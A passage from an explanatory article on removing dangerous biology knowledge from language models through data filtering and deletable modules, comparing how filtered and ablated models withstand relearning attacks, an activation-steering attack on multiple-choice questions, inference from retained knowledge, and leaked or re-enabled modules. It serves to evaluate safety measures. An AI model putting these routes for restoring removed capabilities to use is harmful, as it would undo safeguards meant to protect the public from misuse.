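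These filtered models seem much more durable than those of Shilov and colleagues, which caught up with the ordinary model after at most 92 million biology tokens. The measures differ, since EleutherAI tested answers to exam questions and Shilov and colleagues measured loss. The amount of removed text probably matters too. In the Wikipedia experiment, the attack used about half as much biology text as the ordinary model had read. EleutherAI's stronger filter removed over 8% of the documents. If these were of average length, they contained more than 40 billion tokens, and the attack on its models supplied less than 1% of that. The comparison is rough because much of the removed text was harmless, but it suggests that a capability is harder to restore when learning it takes a lot of text.

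One attack, however, was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions. The researchers altered the vectors inside the models as the models read a question, instead of retraining them. The attack had little success when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. EleutherAI suspects that it taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests and did not uncover hidden knowledge.

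Neither SGTM nor GRAM has been tested against an attack like this one at a similar scale. The SGTM model had 254 million parameters, and the larger GRAM models were attacked with only half a million tokens per domain, though these were repeated many times. It is encouraging that the models resembled filtered models under those conditions, but they may not after an attack with 300 million tokens of varied text.

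### What an ablated model can still do

A model can pass the relearning test and still help with the removed subject. If a developer deletes a virology module but keeps general biology in the shared weights, the model may still contain information about how cells take in foreign material, how proteins change shape and how laboratories grow tissue. It could use this to infer some of what was in the virology papers. The relearning test wouldn't detect this, because a filtered model with the same general knowledge could do the same. The definition used by Deeb and Roger also leaves out anything a model can infer. Such inference is likely to matter more for models that reason well than for the small ones in these experiments.

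Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, as EleutherAI found, and ablated models probably can too.

The relearning results apply to a module that the developer has deleted. When a company only switches a module off for certain customers, the weights are still on its servers, and anyone who gained control of the model could restore the capability without any training by changing t from 0 to 1. The separation then depends on the company's security, as it would if the company stored two separate models.

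Leaks are a further risk if a developer publishes the shared weights and reserves the modules for vetted users. If one of those users leaked a module, anyone with the published model could add it back, because the module fits the particular shared weights it was trained with. A module from the GRAM model with 800 million parameters would take up only about 100 megabytes, so it would be easy to pass on. The developer could prevent such leaks by keeping the modules on its own servers, or by destroying them before publishing the shared weights.
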